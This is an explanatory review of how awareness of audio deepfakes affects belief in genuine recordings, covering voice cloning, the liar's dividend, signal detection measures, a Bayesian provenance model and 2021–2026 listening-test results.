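# Public awareness of audio deepfakes and belief in genuine recordings

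## What it means to disbelieve a genuine recording

In 2025 forensic experts examined a recording of Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia, that was suspected of being an AI fake. A native Spanish linguist studied the rhythm and grammar of the speech and helped confirm that the recording was authentic, as Wojciak and anlen of the human rights organisation WITNESS recount in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (2025).

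An audio deepfake is speech made or altered with AI to sound like a recording of a real person. A genuine recording contains words that the speaker did say and has not been materially altered. Most public discussion of audio deepfakes concerns people who believe a fake. The opposite mistake is to disbelieve a genuine recording, and the worry is that people will make it more often as they learn that software can copy any voice. Someone caught on tape could then benefit by calling the tape fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend.

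### How voice cloning works

Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, distinguish voice cloning from text-to-speech and voice conversion. Text-to-speech reads text aloud in whatever voice the system offers. Voice conversion changes the voice in one person's speech to another person's while keeping the words. Voice cloning needs only a sample of the target's speech and a text, which can be any sentence the user types. A neural network called a speaker encoder reduces the sample to a list of numbers that captures what is distinctive about the voice. A second network uses those numbers and the text to predict the acoustic features of that person saying those words, and a component called a vocoder turns the features into sound.

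Early voice-cloning systems needed a large database of speech from each speaker. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes models that clone a voice from three seconds of speech, and the team released them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute et al., 2026) presents a cloning model, also released, that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone.

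Three seconds of speech is closer to the minimum for cloning a voice than to the ideal. *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) reports that listeners rated clones made from two seconds of speech only slightly lower for likeness to the speaker (3.87) than those made from six seconds (4.02) or eight (4.03). *Alania-2* (2026), on a Turkish system, found that longer samples helped more. Likeness, as scored by software, rose from 0.56 at five seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 at 20 to 30 seconds. Noise in the sample did far more harm than short length. When the noise was only 12 decibels below the speech, the model skipped 29–49% of the words.

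*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak et al., 2026) compared several voice-cloning systems on read speech, meetings, emotional speech and air-traffic control. The kind of speech explained four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of system. A system that reads a sentence convincingly may therefore do worse at a heated phone call, the kind of speech on many leaked tapes. Still, politicians leave hours of clean speech online, so the claim "anyone could have cloned my voice" is now roughly true for them, and a politician can use it to dismiss a genuine recording.

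### Why audio is hard to check

A sound file lacks the visual clues a video can offer, such as a face, moving lips, a room or a street that somebody can identify. *Audio deepfakes much noise about one thing*, from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, makes this comparison. In GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide for investigative journalists, the Ukrainian fact-checker Olga Yurkova adds that audio fakes can spread through WhatsApp chats. *Human detection of political deepfakes across transcripts audio and video* (2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 participants, who told real political speeches from fabricated ones more accurately with sound and picture than from text alone. These results are consistent with the comparison, but they do not isolate the effect of audio.

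Leaked recordings also tend to be short. In a leaked clip of about a minute, Sheikh Hasina, then prime minister of Bangladesh, says in an 18-second passage that she authorised lethal weapons against protesters, according to the magazine Dhaka Courier. Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) describes a 26-second recording, with poor sound, that an Indian politician called a deepfake.

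Audio files often change on their way to the public. Messaging apps compress them and commonly discard the data that came with the original, such as the time of recording and the device. Wojciak and anlen report that one alleged WhatsApp conversation involving Morales reached analysts as a recording of the leak playing on another device. They also report that background noise and people talking over one another made the results of detection software less certain across their audio cases. The news outlet Criterio.hn (2026) published forensic notes on a set of leaked files, all of phone-like quality, one of which had an irregularity about 14 seconds in. This was consistent both with a real recording in which the speaker, surroundings or device had changed and with a fake in which someone had generated or spliced in the opening. In a Nigerian case that WITNESS describes, forensic experts could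 reach no firm conclusion about a leaked conversation.

Several technical aids can supply some of the missing evidence. A detector is software that estimates from the sound alone whether speech is synthetic. A provenance manifest is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file. A watermark is a hidden, software-readable signal that a developer adds to audio, usually to mark it as AI-made.

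### Four outcomes, and why accuracy hides one of them

A listener who has to call a recording genuine or fake can make two kinds of error. The more familiar one is being deceived, which means calling a fake recording genuine. The other is a false alarm, in which the listener disbelieves a genuine recording and calls it fake.

Studies often report only overall accuracy, the share of all answers that were right. The invented figures below show what this measure leaves out. Each listener hears 100 fakes and 100 genuine recordings.

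| Listener | Fakes called fake | Fakes called genuine | Genuine called genuine | Genuine called fake | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50 | 50 | 90 | 10 | 70% |
| Balanced | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Suspicious | 90 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 70% |

All three listeners are 70% accurate, but the suspicious one rejects five times as many genuine recordings as the trusting one. The hit rate, H, is the share of fakes that a listener calls fake, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of genuine recordings that the listener calls fake. When half the recordings are fake, accuracy equals 0.5 + (H − F)/2, a formula found in teaching notes from the University of Birmingham. Raising H and F by the same amount therefore leaves accuracy unchanged.

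Discernment is the percentage of genuine recordings a listener believes minus the percentage of fakes they believe. The trusting listener believes 90% of genuine recordings and 50% of fakes, while the suspicious listener believes 50% and 10%, so both have a discernment of 40 points. If a warning turned the first listener into the second, it would produce blanket doubt, which is lower belief in all recordings with no gain in discernment. The better outcome is warranted trust, in which belief in a recording matches the evidence that it is genuine.

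Tests in which half the recordings are fake also make suspicious listeners look more accurate than they would be where fakes are rare. If only 10 of every 1,000 recordings a person hears are fake, the suspicious listener would catch nine of the fakes but reject 495 genuine recordings, and would be right about half the time. The trusting listener would catch five fakes, reject 99 genuine recordings and be right about 90% of the time.

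### Sensitivity and response criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the reasoning. Each recording gives the listener some impression of fakeness. Fakes give a stronger impression on average, but impressions of both fake and genuine recordings vary, so their graphs form two overlapping bell curves. The listener sets a threshold and says "fake" whenever the impression exceeds it.

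Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between them. With fakes as the signal to be detected, the formulas are:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Half the curve lies to the left of the average, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the average, and about 16% to the left of the point one standard deviation below it, so z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

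A d′ of 0 means that the listener cannot tell fakes from genuine recordings, and higher values mean better separation. A negative c means that the listener leans towards answering "fake", a positive c means a leaning towards "genuine", and 0 means no leaning. For the suspicious listener in the table, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.5) is 0, which gives a d′ of 1.28 and a c of −0.64. The trusting listener has the same d′ and a c of +0.64, so these two are equally good at telling fakes from genuine recordings and differ only in their leaning. The balanced listener has a c of 0 but a d′ of only 1.05, and is therefore worse at telling them apart than the other two, despite having the same accuracy.

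A change in c and a change in d′ call for different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of jury instructions about reasonable doubt, which change how willing jurors are to convict without making them better at telling the guilty from the innocent. A warning about deepfakes could similarly change how willing listeners are to call a recording fake without making them better at telling fake recordings from genuine ones.

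Overall accuracy doesn't show whether listeners are missing fakes or disbelieving genuine recordings. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, had 1,768 people judge English audio clips in an online game and compared the results with those of a similar game from 2021. Overall accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.7%. Accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, while accuracy on fakes fell only from 72.9% to 71.2%. Müller and Choong conclude that listeners have grown more sceptical rather than worse at hearing the signs of synthesis.

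Applying the two formulas to the pooled percentages gives a d′ of about 1.21 in 2021 and 0.92 in 2026, while c moves from about 0 to −0.10. The calculation is rough because it combines all listeners and all cloning systems, but most of the change looks like lost sensitivity, as one would expect if newer fakes are closer to real speech. The shift towards answering "fake" looks small. Both changes lead listeners to reject more genuine recordings. With lower sensitivity, a listener who wants to keep catching the same share of fakes has to reject more real speech.

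Some studies report the share of all clips that people call fake, a simpler sign of whether they lean toward that answer. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) used clips with pictures as well as audio, and half of them were fake. Hearing participants called 49.1% of all the clips fake, and deaf and hard-of-hearing participants called 56.1% fake.

Readers who compare studies need to check which answer each study counts as the signal. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), a video study, counts authentic clips as the positive class, so its "false positive" is a fake that someone accepted as real, the reverse of a false alarm as defined above. Some researchers leave the minus sign out of the formula for c, so a positive value indicates the opposite bias. d′ measures sensitivity independently of bias only if the two curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and a test that collects only "real" or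 "fake" answers cannot establish that they are.

### Unprompted doubt, exploited doubt and general distrust

People use "the erosion of trust" to mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

Unprompted doubt occurs when a listener hears a genuine recording and suspects AI without a denial from the speaker or a suggestion from anyone else. False alarms in a listening test come close to measuring this, although participants have been told that some clips are fake. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) provides a video example. The fact-checker traced the actor's remarks to a podcast from the summer of 2025 and reported that six detectors had classed the footage as not AI-generated.

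Exploited doubt starts when the speaker or the speaker's allies call a recording fake because the audience might believe the claim. Mbofana (2026), in *Has AI now created a world of fake or unreliable evidence?*, writes that prominent Zimbabweans heard on leaked calls blame voice cloning "almost without exception". That is a columnist's impression and does not establish that the calls were real. A public claim that AI made or altered a recording is a deepfake denial whether or not the claim is true, but it can yield a liar's dividend only if the recording is genuine. Some denials are correct. The fact-checking charity Full Fact reports that Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, and the Metropolitan Police both confirmed that a recording purporting to be of Khan discussing Armistice Day events was not genuine.

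Other responses stop short of calling a recording fake. After the BBC had the Hasina recording verified, a spokesperson for Hasina's party said that the party could not confirm it, according to the news agency UNB. Sometimes the public does not know whether a recording is genuine. Goodwin (2026), in *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race*, reported that this was still true of a clip in a Michigan race weeks after it had caused an uproar.

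General distrust is a lower opinion of recordings, or of news media, as a whole. It does not always lead someone to disbelieve a particular recording. A person can say in a survey that nothing online is trustworthy and then believe the next leaked call about a politician they dislike.

The three may well reinforce one another. Wojciak and anlen treat them almost as one development, writing that baseline scepticism towards authentic footage is rising sharply and that people increasingly dismiss real evidence by claiming it is AI. They know such claims well from their casework, but it covers only material that somebody already disputes, so it cannot show how often ordinary listeners doubt ordinary recordings, or whether that doubt makes a false denial more persuasive.

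Whether knowledge of deepfakes leads people to disbelieve genuine recordings depends partly on what "knowledge" means. Deepfake literacy covers both knowledge about deepfakes and skill at telling them from genuine media. Studies often measure only one of the two, and someone who has heard that any voice can be cloned may be no better at recognizing a cloned voice.

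## Why awareness of deepfakes could lower belief in real audio

Chesney and Citron (2019) introduced the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* and argued that this dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. They reasoned that awareness of deepfakes makes people readier to doubt any recording, and that someone caught on tape can then exploit that doubt.

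Chesney and Citron expected existing attitudes to help liars dismiss real recordings. Many Americans already distrusted the news media, and "fake news" had become a standard reply to damaging reports. People also tend to accept information that pleases them and to read ambiguous evidence as support for what they already think. The existence of deepfakes gives a politician's supporters an excuse to reject a recording they would rather not believe. If education about deepfakes mainly supplies this excuse, belief should fall most for recordings that embarrass the listener's own side, whereas a general increase in scepticism should lower belief in all recordings.

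The article is a legal argument and contains no measurements of this effect and no definition of "educating the public". A campaign could tell people that voice cloning exists, how common audio deepfakes are, or how to recognise one, and there is no reason to assume these would have the same effect. Experiments on warnings and on false denials have since tested the two steps separately.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

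People learn most of what they know about public events from other people's testimony. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that audio and video recordings help keep that testimony honest. Sometimes a recording exposes a false statement. President Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, but resigned within weeks of handing over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released an audio recording from her phone. Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he only ever heard it through his own body. The public did not accept this, and he soon resigned.

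Rini thinks recordings more often affect what people say without anyone playing them. People speak more carefully about public events because somebody may have recorded what happened. That possibility makes them careful only while they expect an audience to believe the recording. Once they can dismiss any recording as a deepfake, lying becomes less risky even when no recording exists.

Rini worries less about people believing fakes than about people coming to "reflexively distrust all recordings". She expects this to result from "backstop crises", public disputes in which a politician challenges an important recording, experts contradict one another and opinion divides along party lines. Whichever side is right, the audience learns that even a seemingly decisive tape can be challenged. Rini uses herself as an example. Though no fan of Donald Trump, she would probably have serious doubts about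 a tape that seemed to catch him colluding with Russian intelligence, because so many people would have a motive to fake one.

Rini argues that deepfakes could damage trust even though people have known for decades that photographs are easy to alter and still trust one another. Her reasons are that audio and video affect people more strongly than still pictures do, and that a forger who can generate one recording can generate a second to corroborate it. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), she adds that people were able to fall back on audio and video when Photoshop made photographs unreliable, but may have nothing to fall back on if audio and video become unreliable too. She describes her forecast as speculative. Of her historical examples, Fukuda's is the closest to a denial of genuine audio. That denial failed, but few people had heard of voice cloning at the time.

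### How fakes weaken the evidence in a recording

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the information that videos carry. He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of signals, in which a signal carries information about an event to the extent that receiving it changes the event's probability. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the idea with Fallis's example of snakes. Coral snakes are venomous, and some harmless king snakes have very similar colouring. The colouring is reliable evidence that a snake is venomous where only coral snakes live, but it is weaker evidence where king snakes live too, even though the coral snakes have not changed.

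This reasoning does not depend on pictures, so it should hold for audio. Suppose, with invented figures, that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister made a certain remark. If the minister did make it, there is a 20% chance that a recording surfaces. If not, any recording must be forged, and there is a 0.1% chance that a convincing one surfaces. A convincing recording is then 200 times as likely to surface if the remark is real, so hearing one should raise the listener's belief from 10% to about 96%. If cheap voice cloning raises the chance of a forgery to 2%, a recording is only ten times as likely to surface if the remark is real, and belief should rise to only about 53%.

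The size of the loss therefore depends on how likely a forgery is, which Fallis's general argument does not establish. In *Deepfakes, shallow epistemic graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) dispute how serious the threat is and extend their reply to Rini.

Harris argues that fakes can do damage before anyone has made them. Where fakes probably exist, a person who believes a genuine recording may lack the grounds that knowledge requires. Harris adds that someone who knows about fakes may decide that checking a recording would take too long and form no belief about it at all. A test that allows only the answers "real" and "fake" can't record this reaction.

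### Belief as the default

Truth-default theory is a reason to expect less doubt than these arguments imply. The communication researcher Timothy Levine proposed in 2014 that people ordinarily believe what others tell them, and consider whether it is false only when something triggers suspicion, such as an apparent motive to lie, a message that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from a third party. If the trigger is strong enough, they look for evidence of deception, and if they find too little, they go back to believing. Levine thinks believing by default usually serves people well, because most statements are honest.

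The theory is about lies between people, so applying it to synthetic speech extends it, but philosophers have described something similar for recordings. Rini cites the view that people believe what a photograph shows unless they have a reason not to, and argues that the same is true of audio and video.

If that is right, a listener can know that software clones voices and still hear a leaked call without considering that it might be fake. Unprompted doubt would be fairly rare, and a denial by the speaker would matter a good deal, since it is the sort of warning that triggers suspicion. Listening tests, which alert participants to fakes, would also overstate everyday doubt. The theory does not rule out that, over time and after enough public rows about deepfakes, a weaker trigger might be sufficient.

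### Trust through people and institutions

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that recordings never had the independent standing that Rini gives them. In Rini's account, a recording resembles seeing or hearing an event for oneself, and deepfakes would reduce it to testimony, only as good as its maker's reputation. Habgood-Coote compares relying on a recording to relying on a thermometer, which also involves relying on the people who designed and maintain it. A person who relies on a recording depends on the people who made, edited and distributed it, and on rules that punish faking.

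After the 1869 trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of supposed spirits, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later, Eugène Appert sold montages of atrocities by the Paris Commune, made by putting Communards' heads on actors' bodies. Newspapers routinely altered photographs in the late nineteenth century. News photographers later won the public's trust by committing to accuracy and condemning colleagues who faked pictures, although pictures had not become harder to fake. Habgood-Coote concludes that deceptive deepfakes make recordings somewhat less reliable without changing what kind of evidence they are.

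Habgood-Coote's account is a good answer to the claim that all recordings will become worthless, but it is less reassuring about leaked audio. A newspaper risks its reputation when it publishes a photograph, whereas a leaked call may reach listeners through a messaging app from someone they can't identify. The account implies that such a clip never deserved much trust. However, it describes when people have good grounds for belief, and people may react quite differently from what those grounds justify. One supporting argument is also weaker now, at least for audio. Habgood-Coote stressed that video deepfakes needed large sets of images, skill and computing power, but cloning a voice now takes only a few seconds of speech.

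Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, objects that deepfakes should have visibly affected elections by now if they were the threat that Rini and others feared, and finds no evidence that they have. Immature technology doesn't explain this, since criminals had already used a cloned voice to steal $243,000 from a British energy company in 2019. Cavedon-Taylor argues instead that politics already contains so much deception that deepfakes add little. This objection applies mainly to fakes that mislead voters. Belief in genuine recordings could fall without changing an election result, and Müller and Choong found that players rejected more genuine speech in 2026 than in 2021.

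### A Bayesian model of belief in a recording

The arguments so far say which way belief should move and leave open how far. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a formula for the size of the effect. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A voter comes across a political recording that has no signature, meaning no provenance manifest that the voter can verify, and that has passed a detector. The formula gives the probability that the recording is genuine:

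Pr(genuine | unsigned, passed) = (1 − p)(1 − g)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − g)(1 − f) + p(1 − s)]

Here p is the share of circulating recordings that are fake, and g is the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature. The detector flags a share s of the fakes and wrongly flags a share f of the genuine recordings. In this model, forgers cannot produce a valid signature, so every fake is unsigned.

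In a worked example of the formula, a detector checks 1,000 recordings, of which 300 are fake and none is signed. It catches 70% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine recordings, so 665 genuine recordings and 90 fakes pass. A recording that passes therefore has an 88.1% chance of being genuine (665 out of 755). In the table, the false-positive rate stays at 5% and the other inputs vary. All the inputs are assumptions, chosen to show how the result depends on them.

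| Share of recordings that are fake (p) | Fakes the detector catches (s) | Genuine recordings that are signed (g) | Belief in an unsigned recording that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 70% | 0% | 96.6% |
| 30% | 70% | 0% | 88.1% |
| 30% | 90% | 0% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 90% | 90% | 68.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 90% | 42.5% |

Without signatures, belief in recordings falls fairly slowly as fakes spread. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, warns that societies "may rationally discount digital evidence altogether". In this model, that would take a very high share of fakes. Even with the weaker detector, 76% of all recordings would have to be fake before a recording that passed the detector was as likely to be fake as genuine.

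If 90% of genuine recordings are signed, only 70 of the 700 in the example remain unsigned, along with all 300 fakes, so a missing signature becomes evidence that a recording is fake. With the better detector, belief in an unsigned recording drops from 95.7% to 68.9%, slightly below the 70% belief of a listener who knows only that 30% of recordings are fake. With the weaker detector, an unsigned recording is more likely to be fake than genuine.

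Darapaneni and colleagues think provenance is supposed to work this way, because it pressures people to sign what they want others to believe. That seems right for a campaign that publishes its own speeches, but a person who leaks a call may have used an ordinary phone, or may have good reason to remove anything that could identify the device. The share g should therefore be measured among genuine recordings of the same kind. If 90% of all genuine recordings are signed but only 5% of genuine leaked calls are, a listener who hears an unsigned leak should use the 5%, which gives a belief of 95.5% instead of 68.9%. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) similarly argues that courts in war-crimes trials should not reject evidence from witnesses and victims just because it lacks a credential, since they record with ordinary devices.

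The effect also depends on how common fakes are. If 1% of recordings are fake and 90% of genuine ones are signed, an unsigned recording that passes the better detector still has a 98.9% chance of being genuine.

### True and believed prevalence

The formula uses the true share of fakes, but listeners can only use their own estimate of it. Suppose that 1% of recordings are fake, none is signed, and the weaker detector has passed the one in question. A listener who knows the true share should be 99.7% confident that the recording is genuine. One who thinks that 30% are fake will be 88.1% confident. The difference of 11.6 percentage points is unwarranted doubt, caused entirely by overestimating how common fakes are.

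Listeners can also underestimate how common fakes are. If 30% of recordings are fake, a listener who assumes 1% is overconfident, and a campaign that corrected them would lower their belief in genuine recordings and bring it closer to the evidence. Whether lower belief in real audio is harmful therefore depends on how common fakes are among the kind of recording being judged. Fakes may be very rare among all the recordings a person hears in a year but much more common among anonymous clips that surface a few days before an election. A listener who assumes that 30% of those clips are fake could be about right, but would be too suspicious if they applied the same figure to a radio interview.

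The model also helps clarify the ambiguity in Chesney and Citron's prediction. Education lowers belief in every recording if it makes fakes seem more common than they are, but it raises belief in recordings that pass if it improves people's ability to tell fakes apart, as a better detector would. A programme that did both could still lower belief in recordings that pass. For example, a listener who comes to think that 30% of recordings are fake, and learns to catch 90% of fakes instead of 70%, would be 95.7% confident that a recording that passes is real. A listener who still catches 70% of fakes but has an accurate idea of how common they are would be 99.7% confident.

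Darapaneni and colleagues define the liar's dividend as one minus the result of the formula, or 11.9 percentage points when 30% of recordings are fake, none is signed and the weaker detector is used. This is how much listeners doubt a genuine recording before anyone denies it. The formula has no term for a denial, but one is easy to add. Suppose that speakers deny every fake and 80% of genuine recordings. After a denial, a listener who follows Bayes' rule lowers belief from 88.1% to 85.5%, and one who starts at 99.7% lowers it to 99.6%. Belief falls so little because speakers deny genuine recordings almost as often as fakes, which makes a denial poor evidence that a recording is fake.

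A false denial could lower belief much more by bringing deepfakes to mind. If hearing the denial raises a listener's estimate of deepfake prevalence from 1% to 30%, belief in the genuine recording falls from 99.7% to 85.5%. Under truth-default theory, one would expect something like this. On these assumptions, the liar gains most from listeners who know enough about voice cloning to find the denial plausible but weren't already thinking about it. The denial has less effect on listeners who were already wary, because their belief was lower to begin with. Education could then lower belief in genuine recordings generally while adding little to the effect of a particular false denial, and Chesney and Citron's claim that liars benefit "in proportion" to public education about deepfakes would be too simple.

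### What the model leaves out

A single figure for the prevalence of fakes doesn't account for people's motives for making them. Many people might fake a recording of a candidate taking a bribe, but few would bother to fake one of a dull committee meeting. Rini doubts her imagined Trump tape for this reason. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their model, which treats the share of fakes as fixed even though campaigns choose how many to make and platforms choose what to amplify.

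The model also leaves out the source of a recording, apart from its signature. Suppose a newsroom obtains the original file and speaks to others who were on the call, and genuine recordings pass these checks 20 times as often as fakes do. If the checks are independent of the detector, the probability that a recording is genuine rises from 88.1% when it passes the detector alone to 99.3% when it passes both, even with 30% fakes in circulation. The figure of 20 is invented, but the example shows why Habgood-Coote puts so much weight on institutions. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, likewise argues that the believability of visual misinformation does not depend only on its technical quality.

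Partisanship is harder to account for, because a partisan split over a recording doesn't by itself prove bias. Two listeners can agree about how common fakes are and still disagree about a tape because only one of them thinks the politician is capable of such a remark. Both may be reasoning consistently. A listener engaged in the motivated reasoning that Chesney and Citron describe applies a stricter standard to the tape because its contents are unwelcome, and would have accepted the same quality of evidence against an opponent. To distinguish motivated reasoning from consistent reasoning, researchers need to compare reactions to equally plausible recordings of politicians on both sides.

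Some people may not revise their beliefs at all. Darapaneni and colleagues cite research finding that false news articles were read mostly by people who already agreed with them and persuaded few others. They infer that the main harm of deepfakes is that they give people an excuse to disbelieve genuine material. The inference is weak, because studies of who believes false articles do not measure who doubts real recordings.

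A denial can also help the person making it without changing anyone's belief. Dashti points out that raising the possibility of AI takes almost no effort, while answering it can require the original file, the device, platform records and expert testimony. The claim may delay a trial even if the judges never accept it. Dashti therefore wants courts to ask anyone seeking extra scrutiny of a recording for a concrete reason specific to that recording, without requiring an accused person to prove it fake. Politicians don't have to give such a reason, and one who calls a genuine tape fake a week before the vote can benefit if experts don't verify it in time.

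## Listening tests: how often people call real speech fake

In listening tests, people judge a mixture of real and synthetic speech without hearing any denial from the speaker, so the tests measure unprompted doubt fairly directly. In three of the tests published since late 2025, listeners called between 30% and 36% of the real clips fake. The tests barely measured what listeners knew about deepfakes, so it is hard to tell how much of their doubt came from that knowledge.

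### One game, played in 2021 and 2026

In *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021) ran a listening test as an online game and collected 14,912 judgments from 472 players on 13 synthesis systems. Müller and Choong ran the same game with newer fakes and collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players on 138 systems. The new judgments date from 2025 and 2026, according to the dataset page, Fraunhofer AISEC's *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes (2026)* (2026).

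The player hears one English clip at a time, can replay it without limit, and answers "real" or "fake". The game then shows the correct answer and a detector's answer. Each clip has a 50% chance of being real. The game picks fakes more often from systems that have fooled earlier players. Under the formula in the 2021 paper, a system whose fakes players catch 60% of the time comes up about five times as often as one whose fakes they catch 95% of the time.

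Players called 35.9% of real clips fake in the 2026 game, up from 27.3% in 2021, while their accuracy on fakes barely changed. The 8.6-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, given the number of judgments. The margin of error on overall accuracy was 0.7 points in 2021 and 0.5 points in 2026.

### Poorer discrimination and a leaning towards "fake"

Between the two games, the pooled d′ fell from about 1.21 to 0.92 and c moved from about 0 to −0.10. The fall in accuracy on real speech can be split into two parts using these figures. If the 2026 players had the same d′ of 0.92 but leaned neither way, their threshold would lie midway between the two curves, 0.46 standard deviations from each peak, and they would correctly judge about 67.7% of both real and fake clips. The difference between 67.7% and the 2021 accuracy on real clips is the effect of lower sensitivity, and the difference between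 67.7% and the actual 2026 accuracy on real clips is the effect of leaning towards "fake".

| | Accuracy on real speech | Accuracy on fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 game | 72.7% | 72.9% |
| Effect of lower sensitivity | −5.0 points | −5.2 points |
| Effect of leaning towards "fake" | −3.6 points | +3.5 points |
| 2026 game | 64.1% | 71.2% |

Players had become worse at telling real clips from fake ones, and this lower sensitivity accounts for about 5 of the 8.6 points lost on real speech. Their leaning toward answering "fake" accounts for about 3.6. On fakes the two effects nearly cancel, so accuracy there barely changed.

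This division conflicts with Müller and Choong's view that players have simply become more sceptical. If only scepticism had changed and d′ had stayed at 1.21, players who rejected 35.9% of real clips should have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%.

Müller and Choong could still be right that players hear any given synthesis artefact as well as they did in 2021 if the newer fakes contain fewer artefacts, because d′ depends on the fakes as well as on the listeners. But better fakes, rather than growing distrust, would then explain more than half of the fall in accuracy on real speech.

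Pooling the players could exaggerate the loss of sensitivity. If players differ widely in how much they lean toward answering "real" or "fake", the pooled d′ falls even when each player is as sensitive as before. Only a very large split would produce the whole change this way, for example if all the 2021 players had a c of 0, while half the 2026 players had a c of −0.76 and the other half +0.76.

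### Which fakes players missed

The results by type of system also suggest that better fakes caused much of the players' difficulty in telling real clips from fake ones. The table shows how often players caught each of five types of fake in 2026. The values of d′ are calculated from these shares and the 35.9% of real clips that players called fake.

| Type of system | Fakes caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|
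| Commercial services | 61.3% | 0.65 |
| Language-model systems | 65.9% | 0.77 |
| Sequence-to-sequence systems | 75.4% | 1.05 |
| Flow-matching systems | 76.8% | 1.09 |
| Systems from the ASVspoof 5 contest | 85.9% | 1.44 |

The commercial services include ElevenLabs and Resemble AI, with which Müller is also affiliated. Language-model systems generate speech piece by piece, as a chatbot generates text. Sequence-to-sequence systems are an older design that converts text into acoustic features, and flow-matching systems gradually reshape random noise into speech. Müller and Choong note that the two hardest types, commercial services and language-model systems, are also the ones people are most likely to misuse, because anyone can buy access to the commercial services and language-model systems dominate among open-source ones.

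At a d′ of 0.65, a listener with no bias toward either answer would call 37% of real clips fake. So if all fakes were as good as the commercial ones, people in a test like this would reject more than a third of real speech even without being overly suspicious.

One comparison is harder to fit into this account. In 2021, players caught only about 50–60% of the fakes from two advanced systems, Tacotron 2 and WaveNet. In 2026, players caught 75.4% of the fakes from sequence-to-sequence systems, which include Tacotron 2. People may have become better at recognizing this older kind of fake, or the 2026 game may have used poorer examples of it.

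The detector did much better than the players, with an overall accuracy of 94.5% in 2026. Müller and Choong's abstract states that it stayed above 94.5% "across all conditions", but their own breakdown gives 83.7% for language-model systems and 84.7% for diffusion systems. They also describe its performance as stable since 2021, when they say it was 95.5%. That comparison is unreliable because, as Müller and colleagues explain in the 2021 paper, a simple detector reached 95% by exploiting a flaw in the test material, where the silence in a clip revealed whether it was real. A second detector, which worked on clips with the silence trimmed from both ends, did about as well as people. These scores don't measure how well a detector would do on a leaked phone call.

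### Practice and beginners

Players improved with practice at first. In 2026, accuracy was 67.0% over players' first five clips and 71.0% among those who had heard more than 15, and it levelled off after about 20. In 2021, players who heard at least 20 clips improved from 67% over the first ten to about 80%. The game's feedback after each clip probably explains much of the improvement, though in 2026 weaker players may also have dropped out sooner. Only 136 of the 1,768 players reached the fiftieth clip.

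Beginners were right about 67% of the time in both games, but the 2021 players then became more accurate than the 2026 players because they improved more with practice. The equal starting accuracy is some evidence against the idea that people came to the 2026 game more suspicious than the 2021 players had been. It doesn't rule that out, because the 2026 beginners could have rejected more real clips and also caught more fakes, leaving their overall accuracy unchanged. Fraunhofer AISEC has released every 2026 judgment with its position in the player's sequence, the correct answer and the player's answer, so other researchers can check how often beginners rejected real speech.

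The 2021 players also had more practice, hearing an average of 32 clips each compared with about 20 for the 2026 players. The earlier study excluded players who heard fewer than ten clips, while the later one excluded only those who heard fewer than five. The 2026 average therefore includes a larger share of beginners' answers, which would lower accuracy even if nothing else had changed.

### Whether the two games are comparable

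A more serious problem is that the real clips changed. In 2021 they all came from ASVspoof 2019, a collection made for a contest between detectors. In 2026 they came from ASVspoof 5, In-The-Wild and LJSpeech, which consists of short clips of one woman reading aloud.

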